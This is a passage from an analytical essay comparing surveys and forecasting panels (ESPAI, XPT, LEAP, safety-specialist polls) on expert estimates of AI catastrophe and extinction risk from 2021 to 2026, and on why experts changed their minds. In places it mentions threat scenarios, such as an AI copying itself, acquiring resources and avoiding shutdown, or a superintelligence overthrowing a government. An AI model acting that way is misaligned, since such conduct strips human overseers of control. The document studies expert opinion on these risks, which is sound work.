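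A bias distorts the measured change only if it differs between waves. The two waves had similar response rates (17% and 15%) and similar invitations. But AI risk was debated much more publicly by October 2023 than in the summer of 2022, which could have attracted some researchers to the survey and put off others.

Critics also complain that the scenarios are vague, and Grace largely agrees on this point. "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" could include many outcomes short of extinction, and the direct questions deliberately include a permanent loss of human power. Some respondents wrote that they had other disasters in mind. Nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction, so a headline that researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction overstates what they said. Respondents may also imagine different outcomes from one year to the next, which the survey can't detect. A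 researcher who had spent 2023 reading about chatbots and disinformation, for example, might have pictured a different "extremely bad" outcome than in 2022.

The last complaint is that people may write "5%" when they mean "almost never". The college graduates surveyed alongside the XPT seem to have done this, since their estimates were far lower in the "1 in X" format. Grace thinks this is unlikely to be a big problem. Someone who believes the chance is one in a million and wants to enter a whole number would naturally enter 0 or 1. Many researchers also gave 10% or much more, and it would be odd if all of them meant something tiny. Those who had thought hardest about the subject gave higher numbers. Grace also knows of only one experiment that has found such a large effect.

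The graduates' first median for extinction from any cause was also 5%, which weakens the point about whole numbers. The next ESPAI survey could test that point by giving the "1 in X" version to a random part of its sample. Until someone runs that test, the level of the researchers' 5% estimate remains in doubt. The comparison between 2022 and 2023 is safer, because both waves asked for percentages.

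### The 2024 wave and other surveys

AI Impacts ran ESPAI again in 2024, but the results do not appear to be out as of December 2026. The FAQ described them as "coming soon". In *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, AlexChalk (2025) asked other forum users for something more recent than the 2023 wave, and Grace replied on 30 July 2025 that the 2024 results should be out soon.

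Because of the delay, the latest published wave dates from October 2023, before o1, agents and Claude Mythos Preview. ESPAI therefore shows how researchers' estimates changed in the first year after ChatGPT, but not how they have changed in the three years since. Other surveys provide some evidence, but none repeats a question often enough to replace ESPAI.

The most useful survey for comparison dates from 2019, when Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 authors from the same two conferences that ESPAI used in 2022. They asked them to divide their probability among the same five outcomes of HLMI. Grace and colleagues report that the median for "extremely bad" was 2%, compared with 5% in ESPAI in both 2016 and 2022. I think it's more likely that two careful teams can get answers three points apart from much the same population than that researchers became calmer and then more worried again,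 all before ChatGPT, without anyone noticing. That is a reason not to make much of small changes in ESPAI.

In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues asked researchers in language processing, the field that produced ChatGPT, whether AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Of the 327 who took part, 36% agreed that it could. The survey is a good baseline because its respondents are close to the technology and the outcome it describes is easy to picture, but someone would have to repeat it to measure change. Only about 5% of the target group took part, and "plausible" might mean a 1% chance to one person and 30% to another.

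The Generation Lab, a polling company, surveyed 216 computer science professors in 2023 about where "we will land with AI in the end". Of these, 72% were optimistic and 17% were pessimistic. ESPAI had a broadly similar result that year, with 68% of researchers thinking good outcomes of HLMI more likely than bad ones. But general optimism doesn't show how likely someone thinks a catastrophe is, and 48% of ESPAI's optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

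O'Donovan and colleagues published a larger survey of AI researchers in 2025, with about 4,250 respondents. Only 4% of those invited responded, so its size is less of an advantage than it seems. Grace, writing for AI Impacts, adds that the team did not fully explain how it chose whom to invite and apparently excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. Grace was defending a competing survey, but the response rate alone is a good reason for caution. The survey had no earlier wave, so it shows what researchers thought after ChatGPT but not how much their views had changed.

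The newest evidence is a survey that Sandle (2026) reported in November in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. More than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The closest ESPAI question, from 2023, was which speed of progress over the next five years would make researchers most optimistic for humanity's future. A slower speed was the choice of 35%, while 27% chose the current speed and 38% a faster one.

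The two surveys used different questions, and a researcher can say that slower progress would be more reassuring without wanting anyone to enforce it. If the surveys were comparable, support for slowing down would have risen by at least 15 points in three years, far more than any of ESPAI's risk estimates changed. Even that rise wouldn't have to come from higher estimates of catastrophe. Someone who still gives a 5% chance of disaster, but now expects HLMI in a few years instead of a few decades, has a good reason to want more time.

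## Forecasting panels and safety specialists from 2022 to 2026

Forecasting panels cover some of the time since ESPAI's last published wave. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about AI catastrophe in the XPT in 2022, and in May and June 2026 it asked LEAP's experts a very similar question with the same 10% threshold for deaths. The 2026 estimates are mostly no higher than the 2022 estimates, and they are lower for the end of the century. Much of that difference probably comes from who answered.

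### The 2022 tournament

The XPT had 169 participants, who could revise their forecasts until 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

| Median forecast in 2022 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe: AI experts (30 people) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI catastrophe: superforecasters (88 people) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
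| Extinction caused by AI: AI experts (29 people) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by AI: superforecasters (88 people) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

Extinction here includes a fall in the world's population to below 5,000.

These forecasts took far more work than answering a survey. Participants spent months writing out their reasons and arguing in teams, but few changed their minds. They disagreed mainly about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time, and whether it would have any practical way of killing so many people. Doubters said the logistics would be extremely hard, people would defend themselves, and an AI would gain little from hunting down the millions in remote places. Others listed bioweapons, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and pointed out that an AI might need to succeed only once. The argument about remote places applies much more to extinction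 than to the death of 10% of humanity, which may help explain why the superforecasters' catastrophe estimate for 2100 is more than five times their extinction estimate.

After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. On that assumption, superforecasters gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 and AI experts gave 6%. Without the assumption, the same people had given 0.225% and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Hadshar concludes that superforecasters more than quadruple their estimate once they assume AGI. But the follow-up question, as Hadshar quotes it, did not limit the cause to AI, and the tournament's superforecasters and experts also gave 1% and 6% for extinction from any cause. The true effect of assuming AGI could therefore be much smaller, and these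 answers are a poor baseline for the conditional questions the institute asked in 2026.

### The 2026 estimates

In the ninth LEAP wave, panelists estimated the risk under different assumptions about how far AI will have progressed by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. A moderate scenario lies in between. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the median expert's forecasts for the slow and rapid scenarios:

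| Median expert forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP 2026, no scenario stated | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| XPT 2022, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The row with no scenario comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), a September post about a new dashboard of forecasts made by AI models. The row's figures are probably the experts' overall estimates, though they would also be plausible for the moderate scenario.

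Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves less time for governments and society to adapt. If every expert thinks so, each one's overall estimate lies between their estimates for slow and rapid progress, and the overall median must lie between the medians for those two scenarios. That puts it between 2% and 10% for 2100, compared with 12% in 2022, and between 1% and 5% for 2050, compared with 5% in 2022.

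Only the 2030 figures leave room for a rise, because 0.35% falls inside the range of 0.08% to 1%. The time left until 2030 also shrank, from about eight years in 2022 to four and a half in 2026. If the risk were spread evenly over those years, going from 0.35% to 0.3% would mean that the risk per year had risen by about half. But few people in 2022 can have thought that AI was as likely to kill 10% of humanity in 2023 as in 2030, so getting through the early years safely should have lowered the estimate only a little.

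### Different people, different levels

The XPT's AI estimates came from about 30 AI experts. LEAP started with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people working in the AI industry, and 187 economists or policy specialists. This wider mix may matter less than it seems, because the professions gave very similar forecasts of AI progress in the first three LEAP waves. Only 7.8% of the comparisons between them were statistically significant, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The professions could still differ more about catastrophe than about progress.

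The way the XPT recruited its experts is a more likely explanation. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people consider AI one of the world's most serious dangers. According to a comment under the institute's announcement, about half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject.

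The estimates for catastrophe from any cause support this explanation. The median XPT expert put that risk at 20% by 2100, as the Forecasting Research Institute reported, while the LEAP experts put it at 10%. Nothing obvious happened between 2022 and 2026 to halve the combined danger of nuclear war, pandemics and everything else, so it's more likely that LEAP recruited people who give lower numbers in general. XPT participants with high estimates for AI risk also tended to have high estimates for nuclear and biological risks, so a panel with lower estimates for one danger will probably have lower estimates for the others.

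AI's share of the total might be a better guide, because it depends less on whether a person tends to give high or low estimates. The median LEAP expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow. Dividing the XPT's 12% for AI by its 20% for all causes gives 60%. This figure is rough, because the 20% came from experts on several kinds of risk and the 12% only from AI experts, but the comparison doesn't show a clear rise either.

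*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends questioning the same panel repeatedly, so that real changes of mind are easier to tell from noise. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) applies this method to a broader question, AI's likely impact by 2040. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated that impact on a ten-level scale that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between them.

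In 2022, superforecasters tended to doubt that AI would progress quickly. By the spring of 2026, they expected AGI, defined as AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at non-physical work, slightly sooner than experts did. Their median date was 2047, compared with 2050 for experts, if AGI arrives this century. But expecting AI to have a larger impact does not necessarily mean expecting it to be more dangerous. In the same wave, 70% of superforecasters and 58% of experts thought AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive.

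The institute's summary of the ninth wave gives catastrophe forecasts only for experts, so it doesn't show whether superforecasters have changed their earlier forecast of 2.13%. It does give both groups' forecasts for a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster put the chance of that by 2050 at 70%, compared with 62% for experts. A forecaster can consistently think such a disaster likely and a catastrophe very unlikely. Some panelists, for example, expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything could kill 10% of humanity.

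### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

Critics had objected to the three scenarios since LEAP's first wave in 2025, partly because all three include a lot of progress. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes the same scenarios. Even in the slow one, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, put the chance of even this much progress by the end of 2030 at well below 0.1%. A panelist who agrees has no scenario that fits, and calling this one "slow" might lead other panelists to expect more progress.

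A LEAP author replied in a personal capacity that panelists only choose the scenario closest to their view, so the slow scenario also covers anything slower and the rapid one anything faster. Some panelists had made the opposite complaint, that AI could already do what the slow scenario describes. The author added that the question was not designed to capture extreme possibilities and other LEAP questions cover a wider range.

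Bouchard's objection looks weaker now, at least for software. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the research group METR found in May 2026 that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model succeeded 80% of the time on software tasks that take human experts about three hours. The remark about extremes is a bigger problem for forecasts of catastrophe. Some experts may think that only AI far beyond the rapid scenario could kill 10% of humanity, and their answer for rapid progress would have to cover that possibility along with much milder futures.

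The institute also had trouble measuring how likely panelists thought each scenario was. It first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. The pseudonymous forum writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, pointed out that the question had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose the rapid scenario in 2030. The two numbers can differ widely. A forecaster who gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't, should answer 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and nobody knows how many others did.

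The institute corrected its report but defended the question, saying that it can check a forecast of the panel's votes in 2030, whereas people may still disagree then about how fast progress has been. That is a good reason to ask about the votes, but the institute could also have asked directly for the probability of each scenario, as titotal suggested.

Karger and colleagues asked other respondents a similar question between October 2025 and February 2026. On average, economists gave 39% to the slow scenario, 47% to the moderate one and 14% to the rapid one, while superforecasters gave 45% to slow and 13% to rapid. The team calls these figures probabilities, although respondents were again judging which scenario a panel of experts would choose. Every group considered rapid progress the least likely. If LEAP's experts agree, their estimates of the overall risk of catastrophe should be well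 below their estimates of the risk under rapid progress.

Even with reliable probabilities for the scenarios, nobody could work out the overall median by averaging the scenario medians. Imagine a panel of three people and, for simplicity, only two scenarios:

| Panelist | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Chance of rapid | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 2% | 30% | 2% |
| B | 1% | 10% | 10% | 1.9% |
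| C | 5% | 50% | 50% | 27.5% |

The median risks under slow and rapid progress are 2% and 10%, the same as LEAP's for 2100, and the average chance of rapid progress is 30%. Weighting the two medians by the average chance of each scenario gives 4.4%, but the median overall risk is 2%. The results differ because the median answer comes from A in one scenario and B in the other, and because C, who thinks rapid progress most likely, also gives the highest risk if it happens.

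### Safety specialists

Safety specialists give much higher estimates than either panel. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, surveyed attendees, 59 of whom agreed to make their answers public. Their median probability for "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25%, and individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

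The best-known earlier survey dates from May 2021. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation known for its pessimism about AI, sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and several other organisations. The 44 who replied estimated the probability that the future would be "drastically less" valuable than it could have been, for each of two reasons. The median estimate was 20% for too little technical safety research and 30% for AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted.

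Going from 30% to 25% looks like a slight fall, but another survey of similar organisations, with 75 respondents, had produced much lower figures at about the same time:

| Survey | What respondents estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 (44 people) | Future drastically worse because AI systems don't do what their deployers want, at any time | 30% | 40% |
| Other 2021 survey (75 people) | Existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 10% | 23% |
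| Other 2021 survey (75 people) | Existential catastrophe due to AI within 50 years | 5% | 12% |
| February 2026 (59 people) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause, before 2100 | 25% | 34% |

An existential catastrophe here means extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. This includes catastrophes caused by people misusing AI, so the 10% figure should have been higher than the 30% figure.

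The May survey had a larger share of people from MIRI, which explains part of the gap. They made up 5 of the 27 May respondents who named an employer, and their average answer to the question about AI systems was 80%. In the other survey they were 1 of 43. But without them and the people who named no employer, the May median was still 26%. The answer format may also have mattered. Respondents in the other survey chose from a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could have made low answers seem more normal.

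The 2026 figure also has problems. The question didn't mention AI, so a nuclear war that ended humanity would count, although most respondents were probably thinking mainly of AI. Respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment means. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum said that the organisers had invited people with similar views and given them memos to read. An organiser replied that many respondents had probably answered before reading the memos.

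There is no good evidence that safety specialists as a group have changed their estimates of the risk since 2021. The 2026 median lies between the two main medians from 2021, and the questions asked in the two years differ too much to show even the direction of any change. A shift to well over 50% would probably have shown up, but a doubling from 10% or so could easily have gone unnoticed.

The median respondent to the February survey saw a 50% chance by 2033 of AI that could automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. LEAP's experts gave a later date, 2050, for AGI, even though their definition left out physical work. The survey's respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give somewhat higher risk estimates, but the link was weak (a correlation of −0.25).

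The February survey came before Claude Mythos Preview, the June order against Anthropic and the staff warnings of September 2026. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano said that September that he now saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The word "now" suggests that Christiano had become more worried, but risk in the very near term is not the same as risk by 2100, and one person's warning can't show how the median has changed.

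## What changed experts' minds and what did not

Survey medians don't show the reasons behind experts' answers, but many experts have publicly explained why they did or didn't change their minds. Surprise at what AI can do has repeatedly changed when they expect advanced AI. It has changed their estimates of the risk much less consistently, and months of organised argument have had hardly any effect.

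### Surprise at what AI can do

Geoffrey Hinton is the best-known expert who changed his mind. When he left Google in May 2023, he told the New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and that he no longer thought so. Within days he was predicting 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. In interviews that month he said GPT-4 had changed his view of how machines learn. He had long assumed that artificial networks would get better as they became more like the brain. But GPT-4 had perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain and stored far more knowledge than any one person, so he thought its way of learning might already be better than the brain's. Copies of a model can also share what they learn almost instantly, which people can't do.

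Hinton revised both the date and his view of the danger, though it is less clear whether his numerical estimate of the danger changed. In December 2024 a BBC interviewer asked whether he had changed his earlier estimate of a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity within 30 years. He answered "not really, 10% to 20%", and newspapers reported that he had raised his estimate.

Yoshua Bengio also revised both his timeline and his view of the danger. He told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that human-level AI, which he had thought was decades or even centuries away, could arrive within years or decades. In a blog post the next month, he asked why he hadn't taken the danger seriously sooner. Part of his answer was that accepting the danger meant questioning the value of his own work. ChatGPT and GPT-4 seem to have made him reconsider arguments he had long known but set aside.

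Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, saw the same systems and did not change his view of how soon human-level AI would arrive or how dangerous it would be. In June 2023 he called the fear of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous". He thought human-level AI was still far off because models trained mostly on text had no real grasp of the physical world and could not plan. He also thought people who feared a takeover were projecting a human wish to dominate onto machines, and that engineers would not build a system they knew to be unsafe. Better models could undermine his argument that human-level AI is far off, but they would do much less to weaken his argument about the wish to dominate, which doesn't depend on when it arrives.

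Other well-known forecasters have published more than one date for AGI (roughly, AI that outdoes people at mental work), so their changes can be followed individually. In 2023 and 2024 most moved their dates earlier, though the researcher Tamay Besiroglu was an exception. In 2025 most moved them later, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the forecaster Peter Wildeford, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Only Benjamin Todd, who writes on careers and AI, moved earlier in this group that year. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier, including Kokotajlo and Lifland.

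Tracking individual forecasters avoids one problem with the panels, whose averages can change simply because different people answer. But some of these forecasters were predicting when the first superhuman programmer would arrive, others were predicting when 99% of remote work would be automated, and some changed their definition between forecasts. People who publish several forecasts may also be unusually willing to revise them. All of these revisions were to the predicted date, so they don't show whether the forecaster had come to think AI more dangerous.

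In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) described a much-discussed change of mind. He wrote in November 2026 that earlier in the year he would probably have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by the autumn of 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in the field, in 88 hours.

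A mathematical breakthrough doesn't obviously show when AI will automate AI research, so Patel needed a further argument. He thinks AI research suits current systems better than mathematics does. These systems are best at well-defined problems where persistence and wide knowledge help and a computer can check the answer. The philosopher Toby Ord had pointed out that there was very little evidence that they could ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel accepts that this matters in mathematics, where people mostly want understanding. But an AI company mainly wants a training method that works, and it can test one by experiment.

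He also had more direct evidence from METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-defined tasks as a year earlier, mostly because of its own use of AI.

Patel had been a prominent doubter, so his change of mind is more informative than another early forecast from someone who had always made them. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) recalls arguing for a year and a half that models' poor ability to learn on the job made them less useful. He still rejects the claim that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work, but he now thinks this weakness matters less for AI research than he had thought.

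### What argument achieved

Participants in the XPT had a good chance to persuade each other. They debated in teams for months, and those whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful won cash prizes. Even so, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side had materially changed the other's views.

Ezra Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3% during the tournament, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap roughly halved, from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6. But the experts' estimate was 12 times the superforecasters' at the start and still about 8 times at the end. Karger thinks there was little convergence if ratios are what matter.

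The gap narrowed only because the experts' median fell. The superforecasters' median also fell, which moved it away from the experts'. Karger was not sure that argument had caused the experts' shift. They may have been reacting to news that more people were paying attention to AI safety.

The discussions often stalled. Karger described an expert who based a forecast on a book by Toby Ord, and a superforecaster who replied that this was only one philosopher's opinion. Some participants blamed the format in comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the subject in the meantime. Another doubted that comment threads suited such complex questions, and a third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

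A less flattering explanation from Karger and colleagues is that people may look for evidence that confirms their view, especially when nobody can soon check their forecasts and embarrass them. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. But a sincere forecaster who expected AI to become dangerous only after several decades would do the same. The same believers also overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts, which is better evidence because it suggests that they misjudged how widely others shared their view.

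The institute then tried again with fewer people and more supervision. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes an eight-week project in April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. The team found the concerned participants mainly through its funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism movement. Moderators ran about 35 hour-long video calls between members of the two groups. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

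They forecast an existential catastrophe, which here meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. They also answered broader questions:

| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, first forecast | 0.10% | 25% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, final forecast | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
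| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The sceptics' median rose slightly, but their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, so it isn't clear that they moved towards the other group. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six cited how policymakers and the public were responding to AI. One cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared, which is the only reason given that sounds like the result of debate.

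Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main problem. The groups differed little on whether very capable AI would arrive this century, but they disagreed about how long it would then take to far surpass people in everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Their similar answers for the next 1,000 years suggest that much of the dispute is about timing. But that question covered a wider set of harms, including a halving of the population and very low wellbeing, so the agreement is partly about milder outcomes.

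This reflected different views of what counts as evidence. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The concerned group started from the observation that many animals died out after a more intelligent species arrived. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that the concerned group had to rely on theory because it was predicting a break with history. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that it is wrong too. That reply would be more convincing if people with good records on short-range questions were known to forecast well on questions about 2100.

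### Evidence that could still change their minds

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked what evidence by 2030 would change each group's forecasts. One of the best candidates was a finding by METR or a similar body that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. According to Karger, the sceptics put the chance of such a finding at about 1% and said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%.

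The sceptics would raise their estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, if the finding occurred, but they gave it only a 1% chance. A consistent forecaster's present estimate must equal the average of their possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each one is. If x is the sceptics' estimate after no such finding, then 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × x = 0.1%, so x is about 0.09%, which is barely below their present estimate. The concerned group would become less worried if years passed without the finding. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer was expected to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only 1.2 points.

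The groups also differed in which evidence they found most useful. The concerned participants mostly wanted to know the results of research on controlling AI, though a war between major powers would also have changed their forecasts. Sceptics looked for new lethal technologies and for demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities mattered little to either group. This helps explain why an expert can be astonished by a new model and expect advanced AI years sooner without changing their estimate of the risk.

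### Whether the more accurate forecasters were more worried

If the most accurate forecasters had also been the most worried, or the least, everyone else would have had a reason to move towards their view. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports a 2025 check of forecasts on the 38 of 172 XPT questions that had known answers by then. Four were about AI, covering three benchmarks (MATH for mathematics problems, MMLU for exam questions across many subjects, and QuALITY for reading comprehension) and the International Mathematical Olympiad.

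| Probability given in 2022 to what happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH result | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU result | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY result | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI, but the experts, who also gave higher risk estimates, underestimated it by less. This does not show that the more worried group was right about the risk, because over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Among individuals, the correlation between accuracy and each long-term risk estimate was close to zero.

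Many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI. For example, both groups expected green hydrogen to become cheaper than it did, and experts were further off, with a median forecast of $3.50 per kilogram against an actual price of $7.50. Someone who expects every technology to advance quickly would do well on the AI benchmarks and badly on hydrogen, and the two would partly cancel out. A correlation based only on the AI questions would be more relevant, but there are only four, and they mostly measure whether AI improved faster than people expected. Forecasting that correctly doesn't require any particular view about whether AI will be dangerous.

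Hadshar describes another measure, which rewarded participants for predicting other participants' answers. People who did this well tended to give lower risk estimates. Among AI experts, the top fifth gave a median of 3% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, a quarter of the median for all AI experts. This evidence is also weak. The top fifth was only five people, and superforecasters outscored experts mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters.

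The accuracy results are a good reason to revise forecast dates, and superforecasters have since moved theirs slightly earlier than the experts'. The results don't show which group's risk estimate deserves more trust. More questions will be settled in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability of that at 1% and experts at 9%.

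### Why faster progress need not mean a higher estimate

Someone who now expects advanced AI sooner still has to judge how that affects the risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will transform society and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they think how fast people and organisations change will limit its effects more than the technology will. For example, AI may well find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years without reform. If they are right, getting a model five years earlier would bring its effects forward by less than five years.

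In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor set out a version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), which compared AI to electricity and the internet. In 2026, Kapoor and colleagues took seriously the possibility that AI would automate AI research, but reported that when they tested the best AI agents, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents wrote. They want a wide range of defences against AI risks, with far more effort to make society resilient. They therefore think faster progress makes reform more urgent, but not that it makes disaster the likely result.

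Their argument is stronger for some dangers than for others. An AI system can't run hospitals or power stations until people connect it to them, so slow adoption gives some protection. But someone can use a model to help make a biological weapon without waiting for institutions to adopt it. Slow institutions may even add to the danger, since governments and companies also have to change to defend themselves.

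People who think safety depends on preparation draw the opposite conclusion from fast progress. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises Christiano as seeing a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. Without a slowdown, Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government within a year. He wants developers to pause work on better algorithms at the frontier until security and alignment have caught up. On this view, faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time for that work.

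Even people who agree that speed matters can disagree about how dangerous the resulting AI would be. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) describes a debate between Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo thought it more than 50% likely that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems that surpass every human expert before 2029. Erdil put the probability at about 20%. They also disagreed about how well such systems would treat people, and about how much it matters that current ones mostly seem friendly. Further AI progress could settle their dispute about the date without resolving their disagreement about how AI would treat people.

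The LEAP panel's experts agreed that faster progress raises the risk, but a change in the speed they expect may be hard to see in their overall estimates. Suppose an expert considers only two scenarios, slow and rapid progress, and gives a catastrophe by 2100 the panel's median chances of 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress. If this expert's chance of rapid progress doubles from 20% to 40%, the overall estimate rises from 3.6% to 5.2%. Someone who answers in round numbers might write 5% both times.

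### Colleagues and the public statements

In the 22-person project, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people treat a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of important new evidence than that they merely defer to those around them. Treating it as evidence can be reasonable, but it could mislead people if several colleagues were reacting to the same event, because one piece of evidence would look like several. The participants were predicting their own reactions, so this doesn't show that a peer's change of mind had already changed anyone's estimate.

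The pause letter and the extinction statement were unusually visible examples of colleagues taking a position, but ESPAI's risk estimates did not clearly rise between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. That is evidence against a large net effect on researchers' pessimism, though a small one is possible. GPT-4 and the first serious talk of regulation came in the same period, so one event could have raised estimates while another lowered them. No known survey questioned the same researchers immediately before and after either statement.

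The statements probably served mainly to reveal opinions people already held, as the Center for AI Safety had intended. Hinton and Bengio said they changed their views because of what AI could do, and Hinton said this before the extinction statement came out.

The most direct evidence that a statement changed anyone's risk estimate comes from a member of the concerned group in the 22-person project, who went from 60% to 30%. This participant thought that coordination and a slowdown had become more likely, partly because public attitudes were shifting, and mentioned "a public statement by most of the leading figures". This was probably the extinction statement, which appeared on 30 May 2023, the day before the project ended.

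## American public concern from 2015 to 2026

Americans became much warier of AI in 2023, so the participant who cited shifting public attitudes that spring was right about the United States. Changes since then are harder to establish because few repeated surveys have kept the same wording, and most of those measure general feelings about AI rather than fear of a catastrophe.

### From 2015 to the summer of 2023

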